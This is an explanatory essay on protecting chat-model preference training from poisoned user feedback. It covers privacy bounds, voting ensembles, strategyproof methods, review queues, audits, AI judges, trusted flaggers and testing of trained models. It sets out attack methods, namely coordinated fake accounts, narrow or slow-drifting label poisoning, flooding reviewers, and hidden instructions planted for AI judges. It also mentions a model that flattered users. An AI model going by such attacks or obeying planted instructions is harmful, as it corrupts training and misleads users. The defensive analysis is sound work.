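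A provider could also average each user's labels, so that everyone has the same total influence. This can help attackers, because it gives people who rate only one subject more influence over that subject than people who rate several. Suppose 50 honest users rate ten replies each, one of which is about the medicine, and 40 attackers submit one rating each, all about the medicine. If every rating counts equally, the honest users outweigh the attackers on the medicine by 50 to 40. After averaging, each honest rating counts for a tenth, and the attackers outweigh the honest users by 40 to 5.

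### Privacy as a bound on influence

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee developed to stop a trained model from revealing anyone's data. User-level differential privacy requires that adding or changing all of one user's data hardly alters the probability of any result. This also limits poisoning, because it limits how much each user can influence the model.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, worked out the limit. Applied to accounts, with ε as the strength of the guarantee (smaller is stronger), it is

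P(result with k dishonest accounts) ≤ e^(kε) × P(result without them).

To make a result τ times as likely, an attacker therefore needs at least

(ln τ) / ε

accounts. Suppose a model trained on honest labels has a chance of one in 10,000 of adopting a certain falsehood, and the attacker wants to raise that to one in two. That is a factor of 5,000. With ε at 0.1 the attacker needs at least 86 accounts, but with ε at 3 the bound rules out only attacks with fewer than three. The 20 accounts from the earlier example could raise the chance at most 7.4 times when ε is 0.1, to less than one in 1,000. When ε is 3, the bound gives no protection against them.

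Unlike the corrected loss, this guarantee depends only on how many accounts the attacker controls, not on what they write, which subject they choose or how well they coordinate. Most practical versions add a small allowance for failure, which weakens the bound slightly. Ma and colleagues attacked some simple private models and did less damage than the bound permits, so the real protection may be better.

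The training software limits each user's influence on the model, then adds enough random noise to hide it. The noise also hides some of the preferences that honest users share. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, trained a small Gemma model to summarise Reddit posts, using 50 labels from each of 1,800 users. With ε at 8, GPT-4 preferred its summaries to those of the model before preference training 63% of the time. At the stricter setting of ε = 3, GPT-4 preferred them only 39% of the time, so the provider would have been better off not using the labels.

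An ε of 0.1 requires much more noise than an ε of 8, but a service with more users can offset the effect. In Zhang and colleagues' theory, the error from noise shrinks in proportion to the number of users times ε. Keeping that error the same while going from 8 to 0.1 would take about 80 times as many users, or 144,000. If users sent seven labels each instead of 50, it would take nearly 400,000. These are rough extrapolations from a simplified model, but the largest chat services have hundreds of millions of users. Nobody has shown that a commercial chat model trained this way would still be good enough.

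Zhang and colleagues protect only the labels and treat the prompts and replies as public. In chat feedback, the user writes the prompt and influences the reply, so the provider would need the stronger version, which also protects the text.

Voting offers a guarantee for a particular question rather than for the whole model. Suppose a provider divides its users among 101 reward models, trains each on its own users' labels, and has the models vote on which of two replies is better. If 80 vote for the right reply and 21 for the wrong one, an attacker has to change at least 30 votes to reverse the result, which takes at least 30 accounts because each account affects only one model. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) goes further for classifiers and calculates the smallest number of false labels that would change a given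 prediction. In chat, however, each reward model is trained on labels from only about 1% of users, so on a subject that few people rate, most of the models would have no relevant labels.

### Making lies unprofitable

Other research treats users as voters who each want the model to suit them. A training method is strategyproof if no user can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever everyone else reports.

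Ordinary methods don't meet this standard. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an example, adapted here to everyday terms. Eva cares only about detail and Finn only about warmth. The provider can train the model to write in style A, which scores 0.5 for detail and 0.5 for warmth, or style B, which scores 0.75 for detail and 0 for warmth. The provider picks the style with the higher total satisfaction.

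| | Eva's reported score | Finn's reported score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style A, both honest | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Style B, both honest | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Style A, Eva pretends to hate warmth | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Style B, Eva pretends to hate warmth | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

Eva raises her real satisfaction from 0.5 to 0.75 by lying, and Finn's falls to zero. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, for one published method, a single strategic person can in the worst case destroy nearly all the benefit for everyone, no matter how many other people are honest.

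They also prove that preventing this can greatly reduce users' average satisfaction. With k users, any strategyproof method can in the worst case deliver as little as 1/k of the average satisfaction that the best model would give, or a thousandth for 1,000 users. Collecting more labels doesn't help, because the loss doesn't come from uncertainty about what people want. The proof relies on a theorem about elections by Gibbard and Satterthwaite. Roughly, a voting rule that nobody can manipulate must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options. Following one voter can leave everybody else very dissatisfied, and both of the fixed options may be bad.

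*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses random dictatorship as its main example of a strategyproof rule. The provider picks one participant at random and follows that person's preferences, which is fairer than always following the same person. Participants have no reason to lie, because their answers matter only if they are picked, and then their answers alone determine the outcome. If 20 of 1,000 participants belong to an organised group, the group has a 2% chance of deciding the outcome. However, few companies would let one random customer decide how their model behaves.

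Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the worst case by adding assumptions. They describe replies by a list of features, such as length and warmth, and assume that the provider can set the model's average level of each feature independently. Their method estimates how much each person values each feature and takes the median. Suppose five people's values for detail are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If the person at 5 claims 100 instead, the average rises from 3 to 22, but the median is still 3.

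Because the method has to estimate these values from a limited number of labels, it is only approximately strategyproof. With d features and n labels from each person, the most anyone can gain by lying is proportional to √(d/n). The model falls short of the best possible one by an amount that grows with

√(d/k) + k × √(d/n).

Both formulas leave out constants and a factor for how well each person's examples cover the possible replies. The second term is a problem for chat because each time the number of users doubles, every user has to supply four times as many labels to keep the term the same. The term would be large for a service with millions of users who each send seven ratings a year.

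Some researchers try to limit manipulation without ruling it out. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) calls strict strategyproofness too restrictive and instead limits how much a group can gain by misreporting. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) recommends voting rules that are harder to manipulate than those preference training implicitly uses, and feedback that carries more information than a simple choice.

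Even a perfect version would miss much of the abuse that worries chat providers. The guarantee of Kleine Buening and colleagues covers one person who lies alone about a fixed set of examples, while an organised group has many accounts and writes its own prompts. Strategyproofness also concerns whether people report their real preferences, not whether their ratings are factually accurate. A company that wants the model to criticise its rival can report that preference truthfully. The method removes the company's reason to exaggerate, but the preference still goes into the training data.

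### Rare complaints that are true

The most serious objection to robust training is that it also discounts ratings from the few users who notice a real fault. People with arthritis take the drug methotrexate once a week, and taking it daily can kill them. Suppose a model recommends a daily dose, and 288 users click thumbs-up because they find the answer clear, while 12 nurses and pharmacists click thumbs-down.

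Treat each rating as a vote for the daily or the weekly dose. If the provider uses the corrected loss and assumes that 10% of labels are wrong, the estimated support for the daily dose is

(0.96 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 1.075,

or 107.5%. The formula allows for about 30 accidental thumbs-downs and finds only 12, so it pushes the model to be even more confident in the dangerous answer.

Other defences would also limit the nurses' influence. Zhang and colleagues remove outliers so that they can add less noise. Their software drops a user from a training step if the user's average push resembles that of fewer than half the users in the batch, and keeps everyone who resembles at least two thirds. In a batch of these 300 people, the software would drop the nurses, because they would resemble only one another, about 4% of the batch. With differential privacy at an ε of 0.1, the twelve nurses could make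 any result at most 3.3 times as likely, so they could raise a 1% chance of a model giving the right dose to no more than 3.3%.

A cap on labels per account does no harm here, because each nurse sent only one rating. This is a good reason to start with caps and to be more careful with methods based on how unusual a label is. *SAFER* (2025) similarly criticizes several filters for preference data because they use overall statistics and can overlook unusual but valuable labels.

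Filtering out annotators can also change the results. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the annotators who gave the most inconsistent answers from existing data. This reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They believe that many inconsistent answers don't express real preferences, so the new verdicts may well be better. But a filter that changes so many verdicts needs checking before it is used on safety data.

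*Users as Annotators* (2025) describes a filter that would probably spare the nurses. It shows users replies from two models, one known to be better, and gives more weight to users who tend to prefer that model's replies. This tests users' general judgment rather than their agreement with the crowd on a particular question, though patient attackers could pass this test too.

The objection is fair, but it applies almost as strongly to training without a defence. If the provider just counts votes, the daily dose still wins by 288 to 12. As with the wheelchair users and the station lifts, the provider can't tell from the ratings alone whether the minority is right. It can leave the twelve thumbs-downs out of training, but it should not delete them until a pharmacist has read the answer.

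## Moving the work of checking from the user to the provider

Somebody has to check complaints like the one the nurses and pharmacists made about methotrexate. A longer form asks the user to do part of the checking up front, and a nurse with thirty seconds between patients may not fill it in. The provider can instead leave the button as it is and check the flags afterwards, when it can see which ones would matter most.

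### Labels from reviewers' verdicts

In the safest version, the provider uses flags only to choose conversations for review. A flagged conversation enters a queue, software removes names and other personal details, and a reviewer judges the reply against a written rule. The reviewer's verdict becomes the preference label, so if someone falsely flags a good answer, the training data gains a correct label marking that answer as good.

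Facebook handles reports of illegal posts in a similar way. According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), people review every report that users in the European Union send through the legal reporting form. If several users report the same post, the later reports get the same decision as the first, so 500 false reports against one post require only one review.

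Users sent 653,888 such reports in the first half of 2025, or about 3,600 a day. If each takes three minutes to review, a day's reports would take 180 hours, or 23 people working eight-hour shifts. A large chat company could afford to review every flag this way, but not every rating. If a service gives a billion replies a day and users rate one in a thousand, reviewing every rating at the same pace would take more than 6,000 people.

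An attacker who can't fool the reviewers can still overwhelm them with flags. Suppose the reviewers can handle 1,000 flags a day and honest users send 900. If someone adds 9,100 machine-written complaints about different replies, and the reviewers pick at random, they will reach only 90 honest flags a day. Allowing each account five unreviewed flags would force the attacker to use 1,820 accounts, which would cost about $5,500 if each needs a $3 phone number. Backlogs also arise without attackers. A volunteer who reported child endangerment to YouTube told the BBC that staff generally applied the rules correctly when they got to a report, but that there was "still an enormous backlog".

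Reviewers' mistakes also matter more under this arrangement, because their verdicts go straight into training. A reviewer without medical knowledge may well judge the answer giving a daily dose of methotrexate to be clear and helpful, as 288 users did. The provider therefore has to send medical flags to a pharmacist, who costs more than a general reviewer, and give reviewers an "I can't tell" option that produces no label.

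### Checking a random sample

A provider that can't review every rating can check some of them. If a share s of the ratings is false and reviewers check n at random, the chance that they find at least one false rating is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

If a tenth of the ratings are false, 30 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false rating. If 1% are false, it takes about 300 checks to have a 95% chance. As a rule of thumb, the provider needs about 3/s checks for a 95% chance, where s is the share of ratings that are false. This number hardly depends on whether the dataset has ten thousand ratings or ten million.

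Random checks across all ratings work badly against narrow attacks. If 40 ratings in a million are false, the provider would need about 75,000 checks to have a good chance of finding one. Suppose those 40 all concern the same medicine, and honest users have sent 50 other ratings about it. Five random checks within that subject have a 95% chance of finding at least one false rating. An auditor should therefore sample each subject separately. Five checks in each of 10,000 subjects would require 50,000 checks, so the provider may have to start with the subjects where a few labels could change the model most.

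Reviewers' errors limit what an audit can detect. If reviewers wrongly call 2% of honest ratings false, 300 checks produce about six false alarms. If 1% of ratings are abusive, that adds only three more cases, which the provider could easily mistake for random variation in the number of false alarms. A second reviewer should check every rating that the first one calls false.

An audit also does little to deter people with cheap accounts. If the provider checks 1% of ratings, an account that sends five false ones has about a 5% chance of having any of them reviewed. An attacker who pays $3 per account can therefore expect to lose about 15 cents on each. The audit mainly helps the provider learn how accurate its feedback is and whether its automatic filters work.

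### AI judges

A language model can read every flag, which would take more human staff than a provider could afford. The provider gives the model the conversation, the user's complaint and a written rule, and asks whether the complaint is correct. The model must quote the passage that supports its verdict, and a person reviews uncertain cases.

Meta already lets software decide many moderation cases, though the share varies widely by type of content. Of the 23.8 million ordinary posts, comments and similar items that Facebook removed in the EU in the first half of 2025, software removed 81%. The share was 99% for spam and 94% for nudity, but only 15% for bullying and 11% for incitement to violence. These figures don't measure accuracy, and models have improved greatly since then, but they suggest which judgments are harder to automate. Spam often looks like other spam, but judging an insult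 requires context because it may be a joke between friends. Judging a flagged chat reply likewise depends on what the user asked for.

TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) gives an accuracy rate of 99.2% for the company's moderation systems, which removed about 27.8 million items in the same period. If the rate applies to those removals, about 220,000 were mistakes. TikTok doesn't separate decisions made by software from those made by people in the accuracy rate.

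Results for judging chat replies are less encouraging. In an experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, the AI judge often missed improvements produced by user feedback. It had to pick the better of two replies, which is probably harder than checking one stated complaint. A judge can test a complaint such as "The code uses a function that doesn't exist", but a thumbs-down without a comment doesn't identify what was wrong.

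A judge with high average accuracy can also have a serious weakness. Suppose 6,000 of 10,000 flags are correct and the judge decides 95% of cases correctly. It accepts 5,700 correct flags and 200 wrong ones, so accuracy among accepted flags rises from 60% to almost 97%. But this assumes that the judge's errors are random. An attacker can test false complaints on a publicly available model, find one that it accepts, and submit a thousand versions of it. Human reviewers make mistakes too, but a thousand versions will usually reach many reviewers, and one of them may recognize that the complaint is false.

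The attacker also writes part of what the judge reads. A prompt or comment can contain hidden instructions to approve the complaint, or confidently cite an invented medical guideline. The judge should treat all text from the conversation as evidence, never as instructions, and check factual claims against an outside source. Without that source, a judge built on the same model as the chatbot may repeat its errors. If the model has wrongly learned that people take methotrexate daily, the judge will reject the nurses' complaints.

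An AI judge is therefore best at sorting flags. It can filter out obvious nonsense and send the strongest complaints to human reviewers, provided the reviewers also see a random sample of the flags it rejected.

### Extra questions for a few flags

Some facts are available only from the user, such as whether a station lift actually reaches the platforms. The provider can ask for them without giving everybody a longer form. When a flag arrives, software estimates how much the label could change the result on that subject. If the subject already has m labels, one more changes the share of votes for either answer by at most

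1 / (m + 1).

The limit is 0.2 percentage points for a pancake recipe with 500 labels and 20 points for a local company with four. The service could show a thank-you message after the first click and the question "Which part is wrong?" after the second.

If the question appears on 5% of flags and discourages honest users as much as the account requirement discouraged good edits on the wikis, the provider loses 1.7% of its honest flags instead of 34%. But the losses fall on obscure subjects, where honest flags are already scarce. The provider can avoid most of these losses by accepting the flag whether or not the user answers, and sending unanswered flags to a reviewer instead of directly into training.

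An attacker can also infer from the question that the label matters. Asking it after a few randomly chosen flags as well would make this harder to exploit. Since an attacker can use a chat model to write the answer, the provider should ask for something it can check, such as which sentence is wrong and what the correct fact is.

### Trusted flaggers

Social media companies have long given some people's reports priority. YouTube started its Trusted Flagger programme in 2012 and invited individual users with a record of accurate flags (Tubefilter, 2022). Members could report several videos at once and got faster reviews. In 2022 YouTube limited the programme to government agencies and non-governmental organisations. *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) reports that a study for the European Commission found 47 similar voluntary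 schemes, 31 run by platforms. These schemes often chose members by reputation, a weaker test than the record of accurate flags YouTube first required.

Article 22 of the Digital Services Act made the idea law. In the text published by the Council of the EU, a national regulator grants trusted flagger status to applicants that have expertise in a type of illegal content, are independent of the platforms, and work accurately and objectively. Platforms must give priority to a trusted flagger's reports within its field. Each trusted flagger must publish a yearly account of its reports and what the platforms did with them. If a flagger sends many inaccurate reports, the platform must tell the regulator. If the regulator opens an investigation, it suspends the flagger's status and can revoke it afterwards.

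Published figures suggest that trusted flaggers' reports are much more accurate than ordinary users' reports. In 2017, Google's *Four steps we’re taking today to fight terrorism online* put the accuracy of YouTube's trusted flaggers above 90%. It gave no figure for ordinary users, saying only that "many user flags can be inaccurate". Meta's report allows a direct comparison of how often Facebook removed or restricted the content that each group reported.

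| Reports to Facebook in the EU, January to June 2025 | Reports | Facebook acted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users, all | 653,888 | 126,561 | 19% |
| Ordinary users, intellectual property | 129,103 | 45,392 | 35% |
| Trusted flaggers, all | 401 | 317 | 79% |
| Trusted flaggers, fraud and scams | 254 | 220 | 87% |
| Trusted flaggers, everything else | 147 | 97 | 66% |

The gap is large but less certain than it looks. The table leaves out 339 trusted reports that Meta could not assign to Facebook or Instagram, none of which led to a removal or restriction. If they all concerned Facebook, the trusted flaggers' rate would fall to 43%, still more than twice the ordinary users' rate. The two groups also reported different things. Most trusted reports concerned fraud, while ordinary users often alleged defamation, which a reviewer can seldom settle by looking at a post.

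A removal also does not prove that the report was right. Platforms took down 99.8% of the advertisements that Debunk.org reported, according to its *2025 Yearly Report of Trusted Flagger Work* (2026). For the French child-protection association e-Enfance (2026), the rate was 43% on Snapchat, 34.5% on YouTube and 30% on Facebook, and nearly three quarters of what it reported on X stayed online. Either e-Enfance makes far more mistakes than Debunk.org, or platforms find the bullying it reports harder to judge than fraudulent advertisements. A chat provider should measure accuracy by having a second reviewer check a sample of reports without knowing the first verdict.

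Trusted flaggers also send very few reports. They account for about 0.1% of reports to the largest platforms, according to Euroconsumers (2026), a group of consumer organisations that wants more such organisations to take part. TikTok received just 82 reports from trusted flaggers in six months. Lack of money is one obstacle. Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026) interviewed seven of these organisations for *There is literally zero funding*, a title that quotes one of them. In 2017 Google promised grants to the groups that joined its programme, but a flagger that depends on a provider's money may hesitate to report that provider's most embarrassing faults.

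In chat, the idea may be most useful for subjects where errors are dangerous and most users know little. A pharmacists' society could report the methotrexate answer, and the provider could review that report first, even if thousands of users had liked the answer. The society's reports should get priority on medicines but not on, say, politics.

Giving trusted flaggers priority must not give them the power to decide, though. YouTube says it judges their reports by the same standards as everyone else's. This may be harder when the flagger has official power, as a dispute in the EU shows. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed letting Frontex, the EU's border agency, apply for trusted status and also ask national authorities to issue removal orders. *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that 28 rights organisations objected,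 saying platforms would treat the agency's reports as "proxy takedown orders". The Commission's draft guidelines advise against giving the status to authorities that can order removals, though Frontex could only request such orders. None of the 90 trusted flaggers in November 2026 was a law enforcement body. A chat provider could reduce the pressure to defer to official flaggers by hiding the sender's name until the reviewer has decided.

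### Suspending people who send unfounded reports

Article 23 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to warn people who frequently send "manifestly unfounded" reports, and then to stop processing their reports for a reasonable time. The platform must consider how many unfounded reports the person sent, what share of their reports these made up, how serious the misuse was and, where possible, what the person intended. It must also explain the policy in its terms, with examples, and publish how many people it suspended.

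Considering both the number and the proportion of a user's wrong reports protects diligent users. Someone who sends 1,000 reports and gets 20 badly wrong is accurate 98% of the time, while someone who gets 20 out of 25 wrong is probably a nuisance. A newcomer whose only two reports were wrong has a higher error rate than either, but two mistakes are too few to count as "frequent".

The rule covers illegal content on online platforms, not ratings of chat replies, but a provider could adopt it voluntarily. It would stop a persistent prankster but miss 40 accounts that each send one false rating. It would also rarely apply to contested claims, since a false complaint about a drug interaction may look reasonable. Companies may also follow such a rule poorly. KPMG compared the audits that the act requires and found that auditors gave the most negative opinions on content moderation duties, especially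 those on handling complaints, trusted flaggers and misuse.

Instead of either trusting or suspending people, a provider can give everyone who reports a score based on checked flags. If 60% of all flags are correct, a simple version is

score = (correct flags + 6) / (checked flags + 10).

A newcomer's trust score starts at 60%. Two correct flags raise it only to 67%, while 40 correct flags out of 40 raise it to 92%, so one or two lucky reports don't earn much trust. Patient attackers can still earn a high score, so the provider should use the score to decide which flags reviewers read first, and also send reviewers some randomly chosen flags from low-scoring users. Otherwise, a person whose early reports were wrongly rejected would never have another one reviewed.

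### Testing the trained model

Some false labels will pass every check, so the provider also has to test the model trained on them. The most direct method is to train two versions from the same starting point, one with the latest month's feedback and one without it, and ask both the same questions. Any large difference in their answers probably comes from that month's feedback. The provider pays for the last stage of training twice, but can make the comparison without guessing which users are honest.

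Suppose testers ask each version 200 questions about kitchen appliances. The version without the new feedback recommends a certain brand in 50% of its answers, and the other version does so in 62%. Chance alone produces a gap that large, in either direction, on about 16 of every 1,000 subjects. A provider that tests 1,000 subjects therefore can't treat every such gap as an attack, but it can ask 2,000 new questions on each suspicious subject. A real gap of 12 points will then stand out.

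An attacker can evade this comparison by working slowly. If the brand's share rises by one point a month, no monthly test will detect the change, but after a year the share will have risen by 12 points. The provider should therefore also compare each new version with one from a year earlier, and have someone check whether the large differences are improvements.

A provider that can't test every subject should start with those on which feedback has suddenly risen. If answers about a medicine normally get about ten ratings a week and then get 50 in one week, chance is a very unlikely explanation, but the cause may be a genuine fault rather than abuse. In their study of reporting forms, Sekwenz and colleagues mention that reports on Instagram rose sharply in February 2025 because a technical failure had exposed users to graphic content, for which Meta apologised. A filter that discarded surges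 would have removed the reports Meta needed. The provider should hold the new labels back from training, test the model on that subject, and release the labels if they prove correct.

Staged release, in which a new version goes to a small share of users first, is better at finding broad faults than narrow ones. A model that flatters everybody shows the fault in thousands of conversations a day, but a slander against one company could easily go unnoticed in the trial. Suppose a service with a billion prompts a day gives a new version to 1% of its users, and one prompt in 100,000 concerns that company. The new version gets about 100 questions a day about the company, and if users rate one answer in a thousand, they rate one of these answers about every ten days.

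Even broad faults get through if nobody is willing to stop a release because of them. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. Afterwards it promised to treat hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality as reasons to block a release, even when trials with users look good. It also planned, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model and comment before release. Volunteers can describe faults that a count of thumbs-ups would miss, but organised fans may be the first to sign up, so testers should use volunteers' comments as leads to investigate rather than count them as votes.

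If a fault appears after release, the provider can restore the old version, as OpenAI did within about a day. This works well when the fault is days old. If the provider discovers a planted falsehood only after six months of other improvements, it will prefer to remove the false labels and retrain. To do that, it must know which labels came from the same accounts. Companies that cut the link between feedback and users can preserve this option by replacing each user's ID with a random code. The code gives users less privacy than having no identifier, because anyone with access to the data could see which conversations came from the same person.

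### Whether paid raters would be cheaper

For questions of taste, a company that has to pay reviewers to check its users' labels would generally do better to pay people to make the labels instead. It could choose the prompts, verify who the raters are and show them two replies at once, which DPO requires. Reviewing a thumbs-up from someone who liked a short reply costs about as much as asking a paid rater which of two replies is better, and the company learns less from it. If it wants the views of its actual users, it can still survey a random sample of them.

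For faults, the comparison favours users, because

cost per fault found = cost of one check / share of checks that find a fault.

Flags lower the cost of finding faults by narrowing down which replies the provider checks. Suppose each check costs $1. If 60% of flags are correct, the provider pays $1.67 per confirmed fault. If only 19% are correct, the same as the share of user reports that Facebook acted on, it pays about $5. If paid raters check random replies instead and one in 100 is faulty, each fault costs $100 to find, and a fault that occurs once in 100,000 replies costs $100,000. Shim and Jhaver note that social media companies rely on flags because review is expensive.

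Users also know things that raters don't, as the wheelchair users did about the station lifts. A programmer can run the suggested code on a system that no rater can see and find that it fails. Raters could find more of these faults with better instructions and more time, but somebody would first have to think of testing for them.

Paid raters are still important, because users don't report problems they fail to notice. A pharmacist has to check a sample of answers about medicines even if every user clicked thumbs-up. But paid raters can also be dishonest. The attacker in the study by Kusaka and colleagues was a hired annotator, so the provider should audit paid labels too.
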